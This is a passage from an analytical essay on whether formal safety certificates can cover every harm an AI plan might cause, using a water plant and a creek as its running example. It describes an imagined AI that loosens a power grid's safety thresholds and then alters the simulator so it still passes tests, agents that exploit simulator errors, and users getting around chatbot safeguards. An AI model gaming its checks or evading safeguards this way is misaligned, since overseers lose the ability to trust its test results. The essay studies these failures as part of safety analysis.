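A more recent argument tries to prove that the list must be incomplete. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Robin Young treats the truth about whether something is harmful as a random variable O. Its *entropy* H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain it is before anyone looks. Let S be the specification. The *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows what the specification implies. Young's theorem is that whenever H(O) is above zero,

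I(O; S) < H(O).

This would mean that no specification can completely capture an external, ambiguous concept like harm. Young derives the result from the data processing inequality and the fact that harm is external to the AI system.

The inequality doesn't follow from H(O) > 0 alone. By definition,

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty about O that remains once S is known. The two sides of Young's inequality are equal if nothing remains. For example, suppose the only possible harm is that the tank overflows, and this happens in half of all runs. Then H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that correctly classifies each run as "overflows" or "does not overflow" also carries 1 bit about O. Uncertainty before looking is not the same as ambiguity.

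The data processing inequality isn't enough to show that I(O; S) is less than H(O). If people construct S from some data D, it implies only that I(O; S) is *at most* I(O; D). The stricter bound also requires the premise that the data leave some doubt about what is harmful. This premise is very plausible for harm in general, since people disagree about edge cases even when they know all the facts. But then the conclusion follows mostly from the premise. If no evidence settles what counts as harm, we should expect that no specification based on the evidence settles it either.

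Suppose the premise is true. A specification can still be incomplete in Young's sense and safe to rely on. Take 1,000 equally likely plans, of which 500 are harmful, and compare two specifications:

| Specification | Harmless plans approved | Harmful plans approved | I(O; S) / H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 250 | 0 | 31% |
| Nearly accurate | 500 | 1 | 99% |

Young proposes the ratio in the last column as a measure of how well a system is aligned. By this measure, the second specification is far better. But a certificate is supposed to ensure that no approved plan is harmful, and only the first specification ensures this. The first specification carries little information because it also rejects 250 harmless plans.

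A specification therefore doesn't need to settle every edge case, as long as it rejects the plans it can't settle. But its approvals must be correct, and omitting a creek can make them wrong. The risk for the plant is that plan B is clearly harmful and nobody has noticed, which has little to do with the ambiguity of the word "harm".

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how much information is enough. It proves a lower bound on the information that a stated objective must carry about the true one if an agent pursuing the stated objective is to achieve a given result. One version assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that 500 grams of chlorine kill the fish would then reveal nothing about 501 grams, so a specification would need a separate entry for each amount. Real harms have more of a pattern, so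 a single limit on chlorine can cover many outcomes. The bound is therefore most relevant to harms that don't resemble known ones.

Young also proves that a simplified version of checking whether an AI has interpreted its instructions correctly is NP-complete, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case quickly. This is less of an obstacle to certificates than it sounds, because NP-completeness also means that if a consistent interpretation exists and someone supplies it, checking it is quick. But Young is right that an AI that has to find the interpretation quickly by itself will often have to rely on shortcuts.

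Young recommends adding physical limits on a system's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does. A circuit breaker, for example, responds to the current, whatever anyone intended. A narrow pipe that lets only a trickle into the creek would work the same way. The engineers could install it without defining harm, but they would still need a reason to put it on the drain rather than on the kitchen tap.

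### A bounded domain instead of general intelligence

Supporters of certificates can reply that these philosophers' objections don't apply to a program that plans maintenance at a water plant, because it doesn't have to know what matters in other settings, such as a birthday party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly considers classical AI immune to the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus as long as the goal is to build useful programs rather than computers with human-level intelligence.

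McCarthy's reaction to Dennett supports this reply. In his 1985 notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, he proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow technical problem and finding another name for the wider one. He also suggested that a "Missouri program", which only checks reasoning, could check the argument that certain steps lead to a midnight snack, though he said that even this program "isn't easy".

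A verifier is a Missouri program, so it doesn't have Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. It stops when it reaches the end of the proof. The people who write the model and the specification do have the problem, but unlike R2D1 they can take months over it, consult biologists and walk along the drain.

The reply is weaker when the description of a domain is bounded but the domain itself isn't. Dennett retells McCarthy's story about a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, they answer that it doesn't rule one out either. The answer is annoying because, by convention, a puzzle contains only what it mentions. But a real river may have a bridge that nobody has mentioned, and a real plant may have a drain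 that leads to a creek.

Dreyfus makes a similar point about the "micro-worlds" of early AI, artificial settings for which programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant. In his account, the programmers expected to extend their methods to everyday life but never succeeded. Language models have since learned to handle many everyday situations without producing an explicit list of relevant facts. A verifier needs such a list, so the models' success helps it only indirectly.

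A narrow domain also has dangers. McCarthy observed that specialised programs worked because their builders had debugged the particular facts they contained, and that adding more true facts could make them draw false conclusions. A certificate for the town with the sealed holding tank has a similar weakness. It is harmless in that town, but an operator in the town with the creek might copy it because it doesn't specify where the drain leads.

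Another way to bound a domain is to list what an AI may do instead of what it must not affect. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call a task closed when the legal moves, the criteria for success and the admissible evidence are all settled in advance. Most requests in an organisation are not closed, so Armesto and Kolb propose drawing a boundary around the actions an AI may take without asking. In their example, an AI that rebooks business trips may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the price difference is below a cap. It has to ask a person about an international trip or a visa problem.

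Armesto and Kolb haven't tested this proposal on a working system, but it has a clear advantage, because listing a few permitted actions is easier than listing everything they might harm. However, plan B consists only of filling, disinfecting and flushing, which are all permitted at the plant. Armesto and Kolb recognise that steps which are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together, so they add a separate rule for whole sequences. At the plant, that rule would forbid flushing disinfected pipes, but nobody would write it without having thought of the creek.

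### Naming every particle

A more ambitious way to complete the list is to use physics. If everything consists of particles and fields, a description of all of them omits nothing. In answer to Andrew Dickson's critique of formal verification, Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physical laws account for every phenomenon of everyday life, though not for extreme conditions such as those near black holes or in the early universe.

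Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on Carroll's claim. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model that has been proved to be a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5, the highest level, requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

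A full physical description would leave out no variables. The earlier argument required two worlds that agree on every modelled variable but differ elsewhere, which is impossible if the model includes every particle. Dead fish and living fish are different arrangements of particles, so a specification could in principle forbid the dead ones. The language of physics can also describe harms that nobody has discovered yet. Physicists in 1930, for example, could have described ozone molecules breaking apart.

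The amount of data would be enormous, though. One litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Recording a single bit about each would take around 4 trillion terabytes, and a creek contains far more than a litre. Quantum mechanics makes this worse, because a complete description of just 300 particles with two states each may require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

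Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the amount of computing required is one of the main challenges. They suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles. A proof doesn't always have to simulate the lower layers, as the conservation limit on chlorine showed.

But the layers bring the original problem back, because a sound abstraction can leave out variables from the layer below. Suppose engineers prove from the laws of physics that their model of the tank, the pipes and the filter is sound. Reaching level 4 this way would be an extraordinary achievement, but the model would still omit the creek.

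The laws also don't contain local facts, such as whether this plant's drain leads to the creek or to a holding tank. The engineers have to check or allow for both possibilities.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to translate between particles and the things people care about. The law of inertia does not help at the level of particles, where hardly anything stays the same. Every molecule in the creek moves all the time, and any plan would affect some particles outside the plant. The engineers want a certificate that the fish are unaffected, so they need to define a living fish in terms of particles.

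Defining what matters in terms of particles is hard for fish and harder for ownership. A stolen bicycle can be physically identical to one the rider bought. The difference lies in past events, and in the memories and records of people who may be far away. Physics also doesn't determine which differences matter. "Fridgeon", Fodor's term for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on, is much easier to define physically than "harm".

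Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications as well, from level 0 to level 7. At level 4, logical formulas contain neural networks that have learned which physical states a human concept refers to. For example, a network might classify arrangements of matter as living fish or dead fish. Engineers would not have to define the concept in physical terms, which would be impossible, but the proof would then depend on the network being right about unusual arrangements too. A level 7 specification completely encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts. Even with a model that included every particle, a verifier would need something like a level 7 specification to check that nothing that matters changes.

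The paper also has a general reply to people who think the world is too complex to model. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a specification is met, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. This is persuasive about complexity, because every method relies on some beliefs about the world, but less persuasive about omissions from the specification. An angler who finds dead trout and telephones the plant can reveal a harm that no specification mentioned, and people can arrange to hear such complaints before they repeat a plan.

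### Asking a model what people forgot

People could also ask an AI system to extend their list. Language models are trained on text about fish, drains and chlorine, and they can keep adding items after a person would get bored. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them write world models as probabilistic programs, which people could then inspect, but name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties.

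The evidence on how well language models track the consequences of actions is mixed. In *ProRAC* (2025), a language model works through a series of actions and updates its description of the situation after each one. The model sometimes changed objects that an action did not affect, and sometimes failed to change objects that it did. When an action affected several objects, the model sometimes updated only some of them and ignored the indirect effects. It also invented preconditions, so it rejected actions that were possible. *ProRAC* connects these errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

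For a certificate, missing an indirect effect is more serious than listing a false one. An engineer can investigate a listed effect, such as harm to the creek from filling the tank, and cross it off if it is wrong, but won't find a missing effect by checking the list. The errors reported in *ProRAC* date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) instead presents the philosophers' version of the problem to language models as an ordinary prompt. This can test whether a model picks out the relevant facts in a situation the researcher has described. But at the plant, the description leaves something out, and no answer key exists for what is missing.

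Researchers can check learned world models against known rules. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates a realistic sequence in which a falling cup passes straight through a table. Researchers can detect this error with a rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. According to the paper, such checks cover a "testable subset" of common sense, which as a whole remains open-ended. A model can therefore pass every check and still be wrong about something no rule covers.

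A large vocabulary creates a further difficulty. Klassen and colleagues, who hope that learned models will expose more side effects, list several reasons why people state incomplete goals. The model may have no word for a side effect, or it may have one that the person doesn't know is there. A learned model with 50,000 fluents is more likely to include the word, but the person is less likely to know about it, because nobody will read 50,000 entries. People may also misunderstand what a learned fluent refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". And users without training may expect the system to fill in obvious conditions, as another person would.

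Suppose the engineers ask two language models to list the side effects of plan B anyway. After discarding the mistakes, they have 20 real effects from the first model and 15 from the second, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 23. They can estimate how many effects both models missed in the same way that ecologists estimate how many fish they missed in a count. The second model found 12 of the first model's 20 effects, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the effects, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25, so about two are still missing.

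This estimate assumes that the two models search independently and that every effect is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Language models learn from much the same text, so they tend to notice and miss the same things. If the lists had 14 effects in common instead of 12, the same calculation would give a total of about 21.4, against 21 already found. The engineers would conclude that almost nothing was missing, but the lists might overlap so much because both models tend to miss the same effects.

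The proposals are still useful, since each real effect that a model suggests can become a variable in the specification, and the next proof will then cover it. A language model might well suggest "discharge into nearby water" because it is a common risk at water plants, and regression would then reject plan B. A model that was never given a map of the site is much less likely to suggest the old well behind the neighbour's barn.

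## Whether things stay put when a plan is chosen by search

The engineers' list will always omit some things, however long it becomes. An omission does harm only if a plan changes the omitted thing, and most everyday actions don't. Someone who moves a chair leaves nearly everything else in the town as it was. In the earlier example, where each action changes 3 of 1,000 fluents, guessing that a given fluent stays the same is right 99.7 percent of the time. People can therefore rely on the law of inertia even for things they have never thought about.

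But 99.7 percent is an average over ordinary actions. The average height of adults is a poor guess for the height of a basketball player, because teams choose players partly for their height. Similarly, the share of ordinary plans that harm the creek may be a poor guess for the chance that a plan will harm it when a computer chose that plan as the best of thousands.

### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 candidate plans for the water plant, all with valid certificates, and runs the highest-scoring one. Ten of the plans harm something that the model omits.

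If the harm has nothing to do with the score, each plan is equally likely to come first. The chance that the AI runs a harmful one is then 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent, and the search makes no difference.

Now suppose that harmful plans tend to score higher because they push costs outside the model. The harmless plans' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harmful plans' scores follow the same curve moved up by 2 points. The chance that the best plan is harmful is

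∫ 10 · φ(x − 2) · Φ(x − 2)⁹ · Φ(x)⁹⁹⁰ dx,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The formula adds up, over every possible score x, the chance that one of the ten harmful plans scores x while the other nine and all 990 harmless plans score less. It comes to about 0.67. So a harmful plan wins two times in three, although only one plan in a hundred is harmful.

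This happens because only a plan with a very high score can be chosen. About 1 in 740 harmless plans scores above 3, compared with about 1 in 6 harmful ones. On average, 1.3 harmless and 1.6 harmful plans out of the 1,000 score above 3.

A larger search makes the result worse, even if the share of harmful plans stays at 1 percent:

| Candidate plans | Harmful plans among them | Chance that the best plan is harmful |
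|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed advantage of 2 points. If it is 1 point instead, the figure for 1,000 plans falls from 67 to 15 percent. If harmful plans score 1 point lower on average, the figure falls below 0.1 percent, so the search protects the creek. Whether inertia remains a good default therefore depends on whether doing harm raises a plan's score.

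### When harm pays

Selecting plans that reach the goal can raise or lower the share that are harmful. At the water plant, it lowers the share from a half to a third. The three actions have six possible orders, and three of them pollute the creek by flushing the pipes after disinfecting them. Three orders reach the goal, and of those, only plan B pollutes.

Suppose the AI must also keep costs down. Before the town can use the water, the operators have to spend $200 neutralising any heavily chlorinated water still in the pipes. Plan B has already sent that water down the drain, so it costs $200 less than the other two plans. A search for the cheapest plan that reaches the goal will therefore always select plan B.

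Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, had described the general pattern a decade earlier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". At the plant, the unconstrained variable is the chlorine in the creek, and the cheapest plan puts nearly all the chlorine there.

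A theorem helps to show when Russell's "often" applies. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a world with L attributes, each of which people want more of, and a robot whose objective includes only J of them (J < L). Each attribute has a minimum, and a single constraint limits all of them together, so increasing any one leaves less room for the others.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This would improve the objective, so the state would not be final.

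This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem covers the worse case, where people's well-being falls below any given level. It requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward the system only for the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7:

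| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designers benefit at first, because revenue and engagement started very low. If they judged the system by its early results, they would conclude that it worked. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of the example, every pair of attributes the designers could have rewarded eventually led to a loss.

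### Where the theorem does not apply

The most important assumption is that the plan shares a constraint with the things it might harm. A mountain near the plant doesn't use any water, money or time that the plan needs, so flattening it would not raise the plan's score. Dumping waste in the creek would raise the score because disposal there is free. A search is therefore most likely to harm things the plan can use up to save its own resources, such as the air, the neighbours' sleep or the staff's unpaid time.

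The engineers can therefore ask which burdens a plan could shift onto something outside the model, which is a more manageable question than "what might matter?" The answer won't reveal accidental harms, but a search has no particular tendency to select those, so they should remain about as rare as they are among ordinary plans.

The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises completely. A system that stops at the first plan that is good enough may never reach the extreme state. The theorem doesn't predict a large loss in an attribute that can't fall far, such as the condition of the creek in the town where the drain leads to a sealed holding tank.

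Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot can hold all the omitted attributes constant, every gain in its objective is a real gain for people. They present this as support for research on low-impact AI. But that condition is what the engineers wanted to certify, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to meet when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

Their other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective so that it contains the attributes they currently care about most. This provably improves matters if the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot may be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. People also have to be able to see the omitted attributes getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that they can, but at the plant somebody would have to visit the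 creek to find out.

### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A search can also favour plans that work only because the model is wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes systems that learned to swim or walk in simulated worlds by getting free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions and motion. Very few random movements would trigger such an error, but the search kept the ones that did because they scored well.

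So an error rate that engineers measured on ordinary runs may be far too low for the steps in a selected plan, and the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ would then be too high. The premise that closed pipes leak at most 0.5 percent of their contents a day may fail for the same reason. If the engineers tested the pipes at normal pressure, the test may not cover a plan that runs the pumps harder to save time.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes an imagined case in which an AI changes the model itself. The AI maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Random changes to the software would probably do little damage, since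 even writing a change that the engineers accept takes considerable skill. The paper concludes that, under its conditions, the danger comes from the AI's competence, since random behaviour is safe.

A proof that covers every possible case does not have this weakness. If a program's footprint excludes the town's water bills, no plan the program runs can change a bill, however many plans the search considered. Conservation of matter also limits how much chlorine can leave the plant under any plan. Search weakens premises that rest on how often something has gone wrong in the past.

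### Choosing at random from the top tenth

One countermeasure is to search less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and chooses among those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

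If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. The chance of any harm is therefore at most 1/q times its chance under the trusted distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. The same factor limits the expected amount of harm.

For the 1,000 plans, let the trusted distribution be a random choice among all of them, with harmful plans again scoring 2 points higher on average:

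| Choose at random from | Chance of harm | Upper limit from 1/q | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 1% | 1% | 0.02 |
| The top 100 | 7.5% | 10% | 1.8 |
| The top 10 | 32% | 100% | 2.9 |
| The best plan only | 67% | 100% | 3.7 |

Choosing from the top 100 plans gives up about half of the best plan's score and cuts the chance of harm from 67 to 7.5 percent. For the top 10, the upper limit on the chance of harm is 100 percent, so the limit provides no guarantee.

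A quantilizer can protect something, such as the creek, that appears in no model or specification. Suppose the trusted distribution is drawn from how experienced operators run the plant. They know where the drain leads, so they never flush disinfected pipes. Plan B then has probability zero in the distribution, and the quantilizer will never choose it.

But a quantilizer also can't choose a good plan that no operator would ever use, and it can multiply the operators' mistakes. If they ran plan B by accident in 1 percent of weeks, the quantilizer might run it in 10 percent.

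Repetition makes this worse. With a 7.5 percent chance of harm each week, the chance of at least one harmful week in a year is 98 percent, compared with 41 percent if the weekly chance is 1 percent. A quantilizer that chooses each step of a three-step plan separately from the top tenth could multiply the chance of a harmful sequence by up to 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10). MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how people specify the trusted distribution.

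Carey shows that the guarantee on performance also needs a limit on how good an action's hidden effects can be. Otherwise, a few human actions with enormous hidden benefits could make the distribution look safe on average even if the top tenth contained only harmful actions. Without this limit, there is a guarantee only for copying the humans.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, a player can collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as unwanted. In all three tasks, the agent that maximised the stated reward did badly on the true one, and the quantilizers did better. But only the quantilizer that used the top 1 percent in a hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation of human players. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the protection therefore seems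 to have come from staying close to what people do.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* provides theoretical support for limited search. It proves that, under a mild condition, any amount of information about what people want, however small, is enough for some objective to give a better result than the best policy chosen without any information, provided the objective is pursued with some small amount of optimisation. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation.

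### Comparing whole databases

Tests of AI agents give some evidence of how often things stay as they were. In software, testers can compare an entire database before and after a task, as in the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In it, an agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

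The method works as follows:

1. The testers write a task so that only one final state of the database is correct. For the shop, they ran each task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates for ambiguities.
2. They record the changes that lead to this state, such as returning one water bottle.
3. The agent talks to the customer and uses the shop's software.
4. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and any difference counts as a failure.

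Because the comparison checks the entire frame condition at once, an agent that returns the bottle but also changes the customer's address will fail, even though nobody wrote a test for addresses.

Other benchmarks check less. AppWorld, which has 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, tests the final database against a set of handwritten claims, according to *ProST* (2025). Abrich's duplicate payment request passed because none of those claims excluded it. ToolSandbox checks for required milestones and forbidden events, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), so its designers have to think of the events to forbid. The same paper introduces a benchmark of up to 1,000 tasks in ten domains that again requires an exact match of the whole database.

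Even an exact match can miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may return an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that checking only the end state overlooks what happened on the way. An agent could change the address and later change it back, and a parcel might go to the wrong house in between.

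A failed match also doesn't show whether the agent did too much or too little, so the scores don't measure how often agents make changes nobody requested. Testers have to count those changes separately. *Task Success Is Not Enough* did this and found them in 15.2 percent of office-task runs.

That is a rate for typical runs. It would also apply to the best of 1,000 runs if unrequested changes had no effect on the score. But if the score rewards speed, for example, an agent that deletes a whole series of meetings may score higher than one that finds and cancels the right meeting. To measure the effect of search, testers could take the highest-scoring of many runs and check whether it contains more unrequested changes than the average run.

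The grading method also matters for training. If developers reward an agent only when the whole database matches, the reward discourages unrequested changes. A reward based on a few claims about the result doesn't penalise changes outside those claims, so training may favour any that make the task easier.

A database comparison covers only the systems the testers include. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, through a connection the tests' designers had not accounted for.

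### Why the method does not extend to a creek

In τ-bench, the testers can save the whole database, restore the starting state and run the task again, and the contents change only when somebody uses the shop's software. Nobody can record the full state of a creek in this way. Storms, farms and the seasons constantly change its water, mud and insects, so a complete comparison would show countless differences even if the plant did nothing. The creek also has no single correct final state.

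Low rates of unrequested change in office software are therefore weak evidence about robots and water plants. The agents in those tests work with named records that the designers chose, while physical side effects often involve things that have no name in the agent's model. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the machines went on sale in Asia. Even a robot that observes its side effect may not recognise it as one. For example, it may detect a scratch on a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches.

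Tests of ordinary use can also miss what a thorough search will find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Those users were in effect running a search, since many people tried many inputs and could share whatever worked. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which makes past tests less representative.

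Engineers can still collect evidence about a creek by counting the fish and measuring the water before and after a plan runs, then comparing the results with a similar creek that has no plant on it. This can reveal a large effect, but only on the things someone chose to measure.

The engineers also have to test the kind of plan that the AI will actually run. Suppose they try 300 plans picked at random, and none of them harms the creek. They can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the plans are harmful. Even if that is true, the best of 1,000 plans could still be harmful two times in three. To learn about the plans that the search selects, the engineers would have to repeat the whole search 300 times and test the winner each time. If they did this on the real creek, the first harmful winner would kill the fish. Testing in a simulation is easier, but it can reveal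 only the harms that the simulation includes.
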